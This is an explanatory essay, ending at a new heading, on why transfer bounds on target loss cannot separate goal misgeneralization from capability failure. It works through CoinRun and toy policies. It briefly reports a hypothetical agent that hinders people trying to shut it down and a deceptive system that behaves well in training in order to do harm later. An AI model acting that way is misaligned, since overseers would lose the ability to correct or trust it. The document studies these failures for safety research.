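# Why loss-based transfer bounds cannot distinguish goal misgeneralization from capability misgeneralization

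## What does a transfer bound promise, and in what two ways can a trained system fail?

In machine learning, a transfer bound is an inequality that gives an upper limit on a trained system's average error in a setting other than the one it learned in. These bounds matter because training rarely covers everything a system will later encounter. For example, a spam filter learns from existing users' mail and then has to sort a new user's mail, which looks different. A transfer bound limits how high the filter's average error can be for that new user.

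AI safety researchers distinguish two ways that systems that act, such as game-playing programs and robots, can perform badly in a new setting. In capability misgeneralization, the system becomes incompetent, so it blunders or gets stuck. In goal misgeneralization, it stays competent but works towards something its designers did not want. An upper bound on average error covers both failures, so it is a poor tool for telling which one has occurred.

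### The bound and its three terms

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) proved the now-standard transfer bound in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They considered the problem of sorting inputs into two classes. A hypothesis h is a rule that gives every input x, such as an email, the label 0 or 1, and a labelling function gives the correct label. The loss on an input is 1 if h labels it incorrectly and 0 otherwise, and the error of h is its average loss over a distribution of inputs.

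Two distributions come into play. Training examples come from the source distribution S, and people will use the system on the target distribution T. Each has its own labelling function, since a new user may count as spam what earlier users were happy to read. Write ε_S(h) for the error on the source and ε_T(h) for the error on the target. Labelled source examples are plentiful, so anyone can estimate ε_S(h). The quantity of interest is ε_T(h), and labelled target examples are scarce or missing. The bound connects the two, for every h in the class H of hypotheses from which the learner may choose:

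ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S,T) + λ

The source error ε_S(h) is how often the rule is wrong under conditions like those of training. A training algorithm is designed to reduce this part.

The divergence d_HΔH(S,T) measures how different the two distributions look to the hypotheses in H. Take any two hypotheses h and h′ and record how often they give different labels, once on source inputs and once on target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two frequencies that any pair in H can produce:

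d_HΔH(S,T) = 2 · sup over h, h′ in H of | Pr_S[h(x) ≠ h′(x)] − Pr_T[h(x) ≠ h′(x)] |

The divergence is large when some pair of rules agrees on almost everything in the source and disagrees on much of the target. Ben-David and colleagues first tried a cruder distance, total variation, which measures the largest difference between the probabilities that S and T give to any set of inputs. They dropped it because it can't be estimated reliably from finite samples and because it counts differences that no hypothesis in H could turn into errors. Unlabelled examples from both distributions are enough to estimate the divergence. In practice, one trains a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The better the classifier does, the further apart the distributions are.

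The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single hypothesis in H achieves. If g is a hypothesis that achieves this minimum, then λ = ε_S(g) + ε_T(g). When λ is large, no hypothesis in H does well on both the source and the target, and training on the source alone is unlikely to produce one that does well on the target.

The argument behind the bound takes two lines. Disagreement obeys the triangle inequality: h differs from the right answer at most as often as h differs from g plus as often as g differs from the right answer. On the target this gives

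ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h,g) + ε_T(g) ≤ ε_S(h,g) + ½ d_HΔH(S,T) + ε_T(g),

where ε(h,g) is the rate at which h and g disagree, and where the second step uses the definition of the divergence to carry that rate from the target back to the source. A further use of the triangle inequality, now on the source, replaces ε_S(h,g) by ε_S(h) + ε_S(g). The two errors of g add up to λ, and the bound follows. Suppose, with invented figures, that a filter errs on 2% of source mail, that no two filters in the class change their rate of disagreement by more than 5 percentage points between the distributions, and that the best compromise has a combined error of 1%. Then the filter errs on at most 8% of the new user's mail.

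This simpler form is a step in the proof. The published theorem adds a term for the uncertainty in estimating the divergence from samples. That term shrinks roughly as √(d log m′ / m′), where m′ is the number of unlabelled examples from each distribution and d measures how rich the class H is.

The bound gives an upper limit on target error, and that limit is often high. Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory on classifying Amazon product reviews as favourable or unfavourable, with clothing reviews as the target. The estimated distance from book and DVD reviews was by itself well above one half, which makes the bound too high to be useful for a two-way choice. The theory did correctly predict that sources further from the target would give higher target error. They left λ out of the calculation, reasoning that one list of approving and disapproving words should work for every product.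 In general, they could not have estimated λ without target labels, and someone with enough target labels has little need for transfer.

λ deserves more attention than it usually gets, because the divergence compares inputs and ignores what the right answers are. If two users receive the same mail and disagree about what is spam, the divergence is zero, and the whole difficulty sits in λ. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) makes this point against the common reading of the bound, that low divergence is enough: a classifier can fail on the target all the same. Others are willing to set λ aside. *Euclid's Gift* (2025), which uses geometry problems as training material for the spatial reasoning of models that handle images and text, treats λ as negligible because larger models should come to include a hypothesis that is nearly faultless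 on both kinds of task. That is a forecast about models still to come, and without it the simplified bound does not follow.

*Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) extends the bound's use well beyond spam and reviews, to off-the-shelf driving and robot models. In their account, the divergence term represents the mismatch that local data can repair. As an operator collects more local data, the best mixture of old and new data gives that term less weight.

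### From classifiers to agents

It is hard to tell a wrong goal from incompetence in a classifier. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, mention the dispute over adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier. Some researchers consider the resulting errors malfunctions, while others think the classifier is correctly using patterns that people happen not to care about. The distinction is easier to draw in reinforcement learning, where a program takes actions, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Roughly, the program's capability is its grasp of how the environment works, and its goal corresponds to the reward function.

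The vocabulary for agents needs a few more terms, which Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define with some care. A policy π is a rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does, possibly with an element of chance. A level θ is one concrete situation, such as one layout of a maze, and the source and target distributions are now distributions over levels. A reward function R assigns a number to each step the agent takes. The return of a policy is the total of those numbers over time, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

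V^R(π; θ) = E[ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … ]

Here R₀, R₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E stands for the average over chance events.

Return on its own is an unfair yardstick, since some levels offer more than others. If a reward of 10 lies a hundred steps away and γ is 0.99, even the best policy collects only about 3.7. Regret corrects for this by comparing a policy with the best one available in the same level:

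G^R(π; θ) = max over π′ of V^R(π′; θ) − V^R(π; θ)

In this example, a policy that never finds the reward has a regret of 3.7, and a perfect policy has a regret of 0. Throughout, R stands for the goal the designers intend the agent to pursue. This is an idealization, since a reward is a scalar modelling device and differs from human values, as Zhao (2026) remarks about language models in *From Approximation to Emergence*. Writing down the right reward is hard, but goal misgeneralization can occur even after designers have done so.

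Average regret over the target distribution can now play the part that target error played for classifiers. The theorem of Ben-David and colleagues does not cover policies as it stands, but an elementary inequality of the same family does. Scale returns so that they lie between 0 and 1. Regret then lies between 0 and 1 in every level, and the average of any such quantity changes, from one distribution to another, by at most the total variation distance TV between them:

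G^R(π; T) ≤ G^R(π; S) + TV(S,T)

This is a basic fact about averages, and neither group of researchers presents it as a result. It has no counterpart to λ because the policy can see which level it is in and the intended goal stays the same, so some policy is optimal on both distributions. The bound otherwise has the usual form, with training performance and a penalty for the difference between the two distributions on the right-hand side.

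### Two failures in one game

Langosco and colleagues deliberately produced goal misgeneralization in CoinRun, a video game whose levels are generated by a program, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a few of them. The agent starts at the left and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Touching the coin earns 10 points, the only reward in the game, and ends the episode. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agents were neural networks that received only the pixels on the screen, and they learned to reach the coin reliably.

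The researchers then put the coin in random reachable places. The agent still cleared obstacles and dodged enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the right-hand end of the level, sometimes bumping into the coin along the way.

"Get the coin" and "go to the right" had called for the same behaviour in every training level, so nothing in the rewards favoured the one over the other. "Go to the right" is a proxy goal, written R̃: a different reward function that favours nearly the same behaviour in training but parts from the intended goal elsewhere. A level with the coin in the middle is a distinguishing situation, one in which the best behaviour for the proxy goal is bad for the intended goal. The word "goal" here describes conduct. The agent behaves as if it were maximizing R̃, whatever goes on inside the network. (A later part of the story is how far researchers can turn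 this "as if" into a definition.)

The reward function was correct throughout. It rewarded the agent for collecting coins, and the agent scored badly on it. Langosco and colleagues use this to distinguish goal misgeneralization from reward misspecification, in which the designers specify the wrong reward and the agent scores well on it while doing something they dislike.

In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues give an example of a capability failure in the same game, using an agent whose view they had corrupted by changing the contrast. In the paper, they count a run as a capability failure when the agent dies or gets stuck, so that it reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level. Someone watching can easily tell whether an agent has fallen into a pit or run smoothly past the coin to the wall, but both runs earn 0 points.

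### Robustness as two quantities

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trace the distinction to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who in 2018 separated benign failures from malign ones. In a benign failure, the system performs poorly because it meets a situation it does not know how to handle. In a malign failure, it still acts competently but pursues an unintended goal. Christiano acknowledged that the boundary is not always clear. For example, a system might predict what a person wants and then search for the strategy that best satisfies that prediction. A slight error in the prediction is a failure of competence, but it leads the system to search competently for a strategy that works against the person.

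*2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) divides robustness, the degree to which a system keeps working outside its training distribution, along two axes, capabilities and alignment, whereas researchers usually treat it as a single quantity. A system high on both does what its designers want in new situations. A system low on capabilities breaks in those situations, and its alignment is hard to observe. The worrying case is a system whose capabilities hold up but whose alignment does not, such as the coin-ignoring agent. Mikulik was thinking of mesa-optimizers, trained models that themselves search for ways to achieve an objective, but Langosco and colleagues point out that goal misgeneralization can happen without such a search.

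Mikulik plots robustness on two axes, capabilities and alignment, rather than on a single scale where more is always better, so robust capabilities are good only to the extent that alignment is also robust. Mikulik suggests that in some cases people might prefer a system that gets totally confused in new situations to one that competently pursues the wrong objective.

Distinguishing the two failures matters in practice because greater capability can reduce one and worsen the other. If an agent seeks the coin but falls into pits whenever the scenery is unfamiliar, better jumping will raise its score on the new levels. If an agent heads for the wall instead, better jumping will make it reach the wall more often. CoinRun can't show serious damage from this because no outcome scores below zero, but outcomes outside such games may be far worse. Langosco and colleagues argue that a capable agent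 with a wrong goal can use its skill to bring about arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent agent risks only accidents. Mikulik gives the example of an agent capable enough to hinder people who try to shut it down. A commenter under *2-D Robustness* adds that capability failures may fade as systems grow while alignment failures get worse.

Accidents can still be severe, and "benign" is a poor word for some of them. Huang and colleagues ran a leading driving model in simulation under a deadline shorter than the time it needed to compute its plans, and it collided on 80 to 90% of routes. It crashed because its plans came too late, not because it was heading for the wrong destination. The size of a loss is therefore a poor guide to the kind of failure that caused it. The two kinds need different remedies: faster computation or a different control loop would help the driving model, but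 neither would make the CoinRun agent pursue coins.

Mikulik concedes that the single scale has one great advantage, which is that people know how to measure it. They compare performance on the intended objective in training with performance on the same objective elsewhere. That gap is also what a transfer bound limits, as one sees by moving the source error to the other side:

ε_T(h) − ε_S(h) ≤ ½ d_HΔH(S,T) + λ

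Mikulik knew of no obvious way to tie either axis, capabilities or alignment, to a measurable quantity. A poor score in a new setting shows that the two are no longer both high, but it does not show whether capabilities, alignment or both have fallen.

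## Why does a bound on target loss not reveal which goal is pursued?

Target loss reduces a policy's behaviour to one number, and very different policies can have the same loss. Every error in a transfer bound is measured against the intended goal. Calling a failure competent requires knowing how well the policy does at some other goal, which no term in the bound measures.

Langosco and colleagues observed in 2022 that earlier research on performance outside the training distribution had largely failed to distinguish goal misgeneralization from capability misgeneralization. The usual description of such failures helps explain why. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) start from a learning algorithm that could produce either of two functions, which both score well on the training data but behave differently on the test data. Which one it produces depends on chance,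 such as the random starting values of a network's parameters, and on inductive biases, the tendencies of a learning method to favour some solutions over others. The test score distinguishes the two functions if one does well and the other badly, but it may not if both do badly for different reasons.

### Three policies with the same training record

An invented example, simpler than CoinRun, shows this exactly. In every source level, the coin is at the right-hand end. In half of the target levels it is also there, and in the other half it is partway along the level. A policy makes one choice in each level: run to the end, stop at a coin partway along, or freeze. The intended goal is to get the coin.

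Suppose the learner can choose from a class H that contains only three policies. Policy A always runs right, which is a case of goal misgeneralization. Policy B seeks the coin but freezes when the coin has moved, which is a case of capability misgeneralization. Policy C seeks the coin wherever it is.

All three run to the end in every source level and get the coin, so each has a source error of 0. λ is also 0, because C makes no errors on either distribution. For the divergence, take any two of the policies. They agree in every source level, and they make different choices in exactly the half of the target levels where the coin has moved. Half the divergence is therefore 0.5, and the bound for each policy h is

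ε_T(h) ≤ 0 + 0.5 + 0 = 0.5

C has a target error of 0, well below the bound. A and B each fail in half of the target levels, so both reach the bound exactly and it cannot be tightened for either. Even measuring target error directly, with unlimited data, would not distinguish A from B, because the result would be 0.5 for both.

The same result holds for fractions other than one half. If the coin moves in a fraction β of the target levels, then half the divergence is β, the bound is β, and A and B both have an error of β. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a shift "proxy-distinguishing" when distinguishing levels are rare in training and common in deployment. They are mainly interested in the case where almost every deployment level is distinguishing. In that case β and the bound are both close to 1, so the bound rules out almost nothing.

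Ben-David and colleagues proved their theorem for two labels, while these policies have three choices. The theorem still applies because its proof needs only the triangle inequality, which holds for any number of choices. If h and f choose differently in some level, any third policy g must differ from at least one of them there. Averaging over levels gives ε(h,f) ≤ ε(h,g) + ε(g,f).

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, went further and proved a bound for any loss that is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. Write L_T(h,g) for the average loss on the target when one compares h with g, and likewise L_S on the source. Let f_T be the correct behaviour on the target, and let h_S and h_T be the best members of H on the source and on the target. Then

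L_T(h,f_T) ≤ L_T(h_T,f_T) + L_S(h,h_S) + disc(S,T) + L_S(h_S,h_T)

The discrepancy disc(S,T) is the largest change, from one distribution to the other, in the average loss between any two members of H. When the loss just counts errors, the discrepancy is half the divergence of Ben-David and colleagues. In the coin example, h_T is C. All three policies are equally good on the source, so any of them can be h_S. Whichever policy we choose, the discrepancy is the same 0.5 and the other three terms are 0.

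The regret inequality gives the same result. Suppose a level is worth 1 if the policy gets the coin and 0 if it doesn't, with no discounting. The total variation distance between the distributions is 0.5, so regret on the target is at most 0.5, and A and B both have a regret of exactly 0.5.

### The same bound for the wrong goal

We now score the three policies against "run right" instead. We write f for the behaviour the intended goal requires and f̃ for the behaviour "run right" requires.

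| Policy | What it does when the coin has moved | Source error, either goal | Target error for "get the coin" | Target error for "run right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | stops at the coin | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A | runs to the end | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | freezes | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last column separates A from B, because A is perfect at running right while B is as bad at running right as it is at getting coins. Both target errors together distinguish all three policies.

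Could one get the second number from a bound as well? The triangle inequality in the proof by Ben-David and colleagues holds for any labelling functions, so nothing prevents anyone from writing the same bound for the proxy:

ε_T(h,f̃) ≤ ε_S(h,f̃) + ½ d_HΔH(S,T) + λ̃

Here λ̃ is the smallest sum of source and target errors against "run right" that any policy in H achieves. A has zero error against "run right" in both source and target, so λ̃ is 0. All three policies have zero source error against "run right", and the divergence is unchanged because it doesn't depend on labels. The bound is therefore again 0.5 for A, B and C.

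Swapping the goals therefore leaves every term unchanged. Both goals give every source level the same label, so source labels can't distinguish them. λ depends on the target labels, but it is 0 under either goal because the class contains a perfect policy for each. Getting the two numbers in the table requires running the policy on target levels and scoring the result once under each goal.

Domain-adversarial learning, a popular use of the bound, can make the problem worse. As Zhao describes it, a network learns an internal representation of its inputs that keeps a second network from telling source from target, with the aim of shrinking the divergence. In the coin example, the distributions differ only in where the coin lies, so a representation that discards the coin's position makes them identical and the divergence falls to 0. But a policy without that information must do the same thing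 in both kinds of level, and the best it can do is run right every time. λ rises from 0 to 0.5, the bound stays the same, and the method has steered the learner into the proxy goal. Zhao makes the general point that aligning inputs can't create labels where the source has no information.

Dividing the loss into finer parts doesn't necessarily reveal the goal either. Huang and colleagues divide the loss of a driving or robot model on a new platform into three parts: information that the sensors miss, plans that arrive too late, and mismatch that local data can repair. A vehicle that gets confused on unfamiliar streets and one that drives smoothly to the wrong place would presumably both count as mismatch. This grouping is reasonable for their purpose, since corrected local examples could help with either problem, but it doesn't help predict what the vehicle will do before it gets those examples.

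The table's weak spot is the choice of "run right" as the second goal. B has an error of 0 on the goal "get the coin if it is at the end, and otherwise stand still", so measured against that goal it looks like a competent agent. Any policy is optimal for some goal if the goal may be a description of the policy itself. Shah and colleagues guard against this by asking for a non-trivial task on which the system scores close to the best possible. Most people would agree that standing still near a misplaced coin is not such a task, but that judgment is not part of the mathematics. The second error rate can distinguish the failures only after someone has decided which goals are worth testing.

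### Skill at the wrong goal forces loss

Suppose that a plausible proxy is at hand. The triangle inequality then connects the two error rates. On the target, the two goals call for different behaviour at most as often as the policy departs from the first goal plus as often as it departs from the second:

ε_T(f,f̃) ≤ ε_T(h,f) + ε_T(h,f̃)

Moving one term to the other side gives

ε_T(h,f) ≥ ε_T(f,f̃) − ε_T(h,f̃)

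This inequality is an elementary derivation, not a published theorem, but it distinguishes the two failures more sharply than the upper bound does. If a policy is good at the proxy, the last term is small, and the policy must fail at the intended goal about as often as the two goals conflict. For A, the inequality becomes 0.5 ≥ 0.5 − 0, so competence at running right accounts for its entire loss. For B, it becomes 0.5 ≥ 0.5 − 0.5, so the lower bound is zero and accounts for none of B's loss, which has some other source.

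The triangle inequality also gives an upper limit, ε_T(h,f) ≤ ε_T(f,f̃) + ε_T(h,f̃). Suppose the intended and proxy goals conflict in 30% of target situations, and an agent errs against the proxy in 5% of all target situations. Its error against the intended goal then lies between 25% and 35%. If further practice cuts its proxy error to 1%, the range narrows to between 29% and 31%, so the agent's loss on the intended goal becomes more predictable but stays far from zero.

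*Entropic Projection Alignment* uses the same reversed form of the triangle inequality for a different purpose. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) concerns the estimation of a model's performance under distribution shift, and it proves a two-sided version of the transfer bound, in which target error can be neither much higher nor much lower than source error:

|ε_T(h) − ε_S(h)| ≤ disc(S,T) + λ

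Both errors are still measured against the correct labels. The lower side of the bound limits how much better the policy can do on the target than on the source. It does not show that a poor result comes from competence at some other task.

It is tempting to combine the lower bound with a transfer bound, and so to prove from source data alone that an agent is competent at a proxy and must therefore fail at the intended goal. This doesn't work. Assume that H contains f and f̃, as it does in the coin example, which makes λ̃ zero. The transfer bound for the proxy then says that ε_T(h,f̃) is at most ε_S(h,f̃) + ½d, where d is short for the divergence. Putting this into the lower bound gives

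ε_T(h,f) ≥ ε_T(f,f̃) − ε_S(h,f̃) − ½d

But f and f̃ are also a pair of policies in H, so the divergence covers their disagreement too, and ε_T(f,f̃) is at most ε_S(f,f̃) + ½d. The right-hand side is therefore at most ε_S(f,f̃) − ε_S(h,f̃). By the triangle inequality on the source, this difference is at most ε_S(h,f), the error the agent already showed in training. The conflict between the goals that causes error on the target also enlarges the divergence, and the two effects cancel. Knowing how often the goals conflict on the target therefore adds nothing unless someone also observes how the agent behaves there.

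### If the bound is small

There is a good reply to all this. If a bound guarantees very little loss, it limits both failures at once, and the user may not care which one it has prevented. Suppose the average loss on the target is at most b. Markov's inequality, a basic fact about quantities that are never negative, says how often the loss can reach a given size t:

Pr_T[loss ≥ t] ≤ b/t

When the loss counts errors and b is 0.01, the policy fails in at most 1% of target situations, whatever the cause. A small bound also limits how wrong the goal can be. If a policy errs against the intended goal in at most 1% of situations and against some proxy in 2%, then by the triangle inequality the two goals conflict in at most 3%. The bound therefore rules out a competent agent with a goal as bad as "run right".

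This reply is correct as far as it goes, and it limits the argument to certain cases. One is when the bound is loose, as with the Amazon reviews. Bounds based on total variation can be even looser. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026), which covers training models that handle images and text with rewards that a program can check, proves that a policy's average reward changes between training and test by at most the range of the rewards times the total variation distance. If the test inputs vary continuously and the training pool is finite, that distance can be 1, and the bound then allows any possible change in average reward. The bound is useful only if training covers nearly everything in the tests.

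According to the same work, a small change in reward does not imply a small loss. A policy that always gives the wrong answer earns the same reward everywhere. Even at a distance of 0, its reward transfers perfectly while its regret is as large as possible. Guaranteeing good behaviour therefore also requires good training performance.

A small bound also applies only to the distribution it was computed for. If the coin moves in 1% of target levels, policy A causes little trouble. If a later update then moves the coin in every level, the old bound no longer applies, and the difference between A and B starts to matter.

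The other important exception is harm that is rare and very large. An average does not distinguish many small losses from one large loss with the same total. A delivery robot that drops a parcel in 1% of its deliveries, with a loss of 1 each time, has an average loss of 0.01. So does a robot that never drops anything but causes a loss of 10,000 in one delivery out of a million. Markov's inequality only weakly limits such rare losses. If the average loss per query is at most 1 and a disaster has a loss of a million, the inequality allows a disaster in one query out of a million. For a system that answers a billion queries a day, that is up to a thousand disasters a day. Such volumes are realistic, since *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) starts from the observation that people query language models billions of times a day.

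Ordinary testing is weak here too. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's simulations of deployment estimate how common a behaviour is, but lose resolution once the behaviour becomes rare enough. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* addresses this with a form of importance sampling. Its method alters a model's internal activity to produce a version that gives harmful answers more often, samples from that version, and reweights the samples to estimate how often the original model would give harmful answers. This takes far fewer samples than sampling the original model directly.

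The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that rare disasters could reveal a system's goal where averages can't. It considers an AI engineering assistant that must never suggest an action that would cause large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. It argues that such actions are too complex for a system to suggest by accident. A deceptive system, which behaves well in training in order to do harm later, would occasionally be wrong about whether it is in training. Its probability of catastrophic behaviour would be small, but much higher than a benign system's, and a rough estimate would be enough to tell the two apart.

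That improves on average loss, but it depends on the premise about accidents. The premise is plausible for doomsday devices but false for the driving model that crashed because its plans came too late, since a car can collide without planning to. An estimate of how often a system causes harm still has to be combined with an argument about what harm incompetence could have produced. The approach also assumes a reliable detector of catastrophic actions, which the Alignment Research Center says it does not know how to build. In the center's experiments, its estimation methods had not beaten importance sampling.

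### What a more detailed score can show

In the coin example, A and B both score zero in the levels they fail, so we can't tell from the scores what went wrong. In many tasks, though, an agent can score lower than it would by doing nothing, and there a very low return is informative. For instance, Shah and colleagues found an agent that followed a misleading partner and scored far lower than random behaviour would have.

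A very bad score can suggest competence, because random choices rarely produce one. In a maze with ten forks, each with a right and a wrong branch, an agent that chooses at random takes five wrong turns on average and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of taking ten. Its chance of taking every wrong turn in three such mazes is about one in a billion. If an agent does this, its choices are almost certainly negatively correlated with the right path.

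A very low score is evidence of a wrong goal but doesn't prove it. If the correct branch is always on the right, an agent that always turns left gets every fork wrong without any skill. An agent with reversed steering does too, but it may have identified the correct path, so it would be a mistake to say its goal is to take the wrong branch. The absence of a very low score doesn't rule out a wrong goal either, since an agent may pursue a proxy that is unrelated to the intended goal in the new setting and earn about as much as it would by acting randomly. In any case, the evidence comes from the measured return, and an upper bound on loss can never show that a return is low.

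A designer might respond by grading failures more finely, with a loss of 0 for stopping at a moved coin, 0.5 for freezing and 1 for running past it. When two policies are compared, running past and freezing also differ by 0.5, so the three choices are evenly spaced on a line. This loss is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, so the theorem of Mansour and colleagues applies. On the target, A now has an average loss of 0.5 and B has 0.25.

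So the measured losses separate these two policies, but the bound does not. The largest disagreement in the class is between A and C, which differ by a full point in half of the target levels. The discrepancy is therefore 0.5, and all three policies have the same ceiling of 0.5 as before.

Even the measured losses don't always show whether a policy freezes or is misdirected. A fourth policy might run past the coin in half of the levels where the coin has moved, and collect it in the other half. Its average loss would be 0.25, the same as B's, but the cause would be an intermittent pull to the right. Mixing A with C in other proportions produces any loss between 0 and 0.5, so every loss that freezing can cause can also come from a partly misdirected policy. The finer scale does help above 0.25. Freezing can't produce a larger loss than that on this target, so a loss of 0.4 would show that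 the agent sometimes does worse than freeze.

Designing a loss that separates the failures well also requires guessing the wrong goal in advance. Running past the coin gets the heaviest penalty because "run right" is the suspected proxy. If the proxy were instead "go to the nearest enemy", the same loss might give the competent failure only a middling penalty. Scoring the policy directly against the guessed goal would have been simpler.

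### Better bounds on the same quantity

Research on transfer bounds has continued, and newer results are better than the 2009 theorems in several ways. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, improves the bound for a learner that has labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples. Let opt be the smallest source error that any rule in the class achieves. A learner that simply finds a nearly optimal rule h has a target error of at most about

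opt + λ + disc_h(S,T)

where disc_h is a discrepancy that compares only the chosen rule h, and not every possible pair, with the rest of the class. Theory says that λ is unavoidable in the worst case. Stavropoulos asked whether the same is true of opt, and proved that it is not.

The proof replaces source error by a different quantity, the shift multiaccuracy error:

SMAE(h) = sup over f in H of ( Pr_T[h(x) ≠ f(x)] − Pr_S[y ≠ f(x)] )

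Here y is the correct source label. The first probability is how often h disagrees with a candidate rule f on the target, and the second is how often f was wrong on the source. If SMAE(h) is small, h closely matches, on the target, every rule that did well on the source, though it may differ more from rules that did badly. The learner can estimate the whole expression without target labels.

Let g be the rule that attains λ. On the target, h's error is at most g's error plus the rate at which h and g disagree. By the definition of SMAE, that disagreement rate is at most g's source error plus SMAE(h). Since g's source and target errors add up to λ, ε_T(h) ≤ SMAE(h) + λ. Known algorithms can find a rule, possibly a randomized one, whose SMAE exceeds disc_h by a negligible amount. Its target error is then at most about λ + disc_h, a bound that no longer includes opt. With hypothetical values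 of 0.10 for opt, 0.25 for λ and 0.05 for the discrepancy, the bound falls from 0.40 to 0.30.

That improvement is worthwhile for anyone who wants a low error rate, but every quantity in the new bound is still a rate of error or disagreement, and the result for the coin policies is unchanged. Stavropoulos works with two labels, but these steps need only the triangle inequality, so they also hold for three choices. All three policies have zero source error, and each disagrees with the other two in half of the target levels. Each therefore has an SMAE of 0.5, and because λ is 0, the bound is 0.5 for C, A and B.

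In this example, the policy with the smallest SMAE is a fourth one, which runs to the end when the coin is there and, when the coin has moved, picks at random, with equal chances, between stopping at it, running past it and freezing. It disagrees with each of the original three policies in two thirds of the altered levels, or one third of the target, so its SMAE is 1/3. That is lower than the SMAE of C, the policy the designers wanted. Choosing the random policy makes sense as a way of limiting the worst possible error, because the source data give no reason to prefer one continuation to another. But the criterion has little to do with goals, since this policy gets the coin only a third of the time when the coin has moved, and pursues nothing in particular.

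In testable learning with distribution shift, the learner may refuse to output a rule when it can't certify a low error. Under Stavropoulos's new definition, it may accept only if the SMAE is below a chosen tolerance. In the coin example no policy gets below 1/3, so with a tolerance of 0.1 a sound learner would almost certainly refuse. This would give the designers a useful warning before deployment that policies indistinguishable in training behave differently on the new levels. But they would get the same refusal whether training was going to produce A, B or C.

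## How have researchers told a competent wrong goal from incompetence?

In the coin example, policy A runs past a moved coin and policy B freezes, but both incur the same loss. To tell them apart, someone has to look at how they behave in the new levels and decide whether each policy is skillfully pursuing a different goal.

The simplest check is to score the behaviour under both goals, as the table for the three policies did. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran this check on their own agents and also found that the agents were capable on levels where the two goals agree. On the distinguishing levels, proxy return mirrored true return, which suggests that the agents had kept enough skill to pursue the proxy. This is good evidence, but the researchers had themselves built the conflict into the levels and knew which proxy to look for.

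### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues wanted a definition that does not depend on naming the proxy in advance. They took it from a model that Orseau, McGill and Legg published in 2018, which compares two kinds of explanation for a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions that a policy produces. An "agent" explanation supposes that the policy pursues some reward function R. A "device" explanation supposes that it follows a fixed rule d from observations to actions, with no goal. There are many possible goals and many possible rules, so the model averages over each:

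p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) · η_dev(d)

Here p_agt(τ | R) is the probability that something pursuing R would produce τ, and p_dev(τ | d) is the probability that the rule d would produce it. The weights η_agt and η_dev are priors, meaning how plausible each goal and each rule is before anyone has seen the behaviour.

Under this definition, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and the agent explanation fits its trajectories there better than the device explanation, meaning that p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average. If reward is low and the device explanation fits better, it is a capability failure. Bayes' rule then ranks the candidate goals, since the probability of a goal R given the behaviour is proportional to p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R), where η_agt(R) is the prior on R. The candidates only have to include the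 proxy goal for this ranking to cover it.

A sensible prior would also give very little weight to contrived goals, such as the one that made policy B look competent.

Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on a 20-by-20 grid with four possible moves. They scripted trajectories to imitate each kind of behaviour instead of training agents. The candidate goals, weighted equally, were all the accessible squares plus the intended goal. To allow for imperfect agents, they assumed that an agent usually takes the best move and otherwise moves at random, and they averaged over every possible rate of random moves. A device's only input was the kind of cell ahead of it. The table gives negative log probabilities, so a lower number means a better fit.

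| Scripted behaviour | Agent explanation | Device explanation | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Walks to the usual place after the goal has moved (goal failure) | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random after the start has moved (capability failure) | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Walks to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

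For the goal failure, the gap of 15.9 means that the behaviour is about eight million times more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation. For the capability failure, the behaviour is slightly more probable under the device explanation. The policy that reaches the goal everywhere also counts as an agent, and only its high reward distinguishes it from the goal failure.

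The figure of 69 shows how easy this test was. The script for the capability failure made up to fifty random moves, and fifty random choices among four moves have a negative log probability of 50 × ln 4, or about 69. So the device explanation did about as well as guessing every move, and the agent explanation did slightly worse. The method separated purposeful walking from random walking, but real incompetence is often more orderly. An agent stuck against a wall may look as if its goal is the square it occupies, which is on the list of candidate goals.

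Langosco and colleagues concede that defining a useful prior over goals is generally hard, and that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. They would also have liked to define "something pursuing R" by training a real learning algorithm on R and recording what it does, but this is also intractable in practice. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, note that Orseau and colleagues had also tested their model only in small gridworlds. Nobody in this line of work ran this kind of test on the CoinRun agent, because CoinRun's levels are far too complicated.

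### Is the system capable of the intended task?

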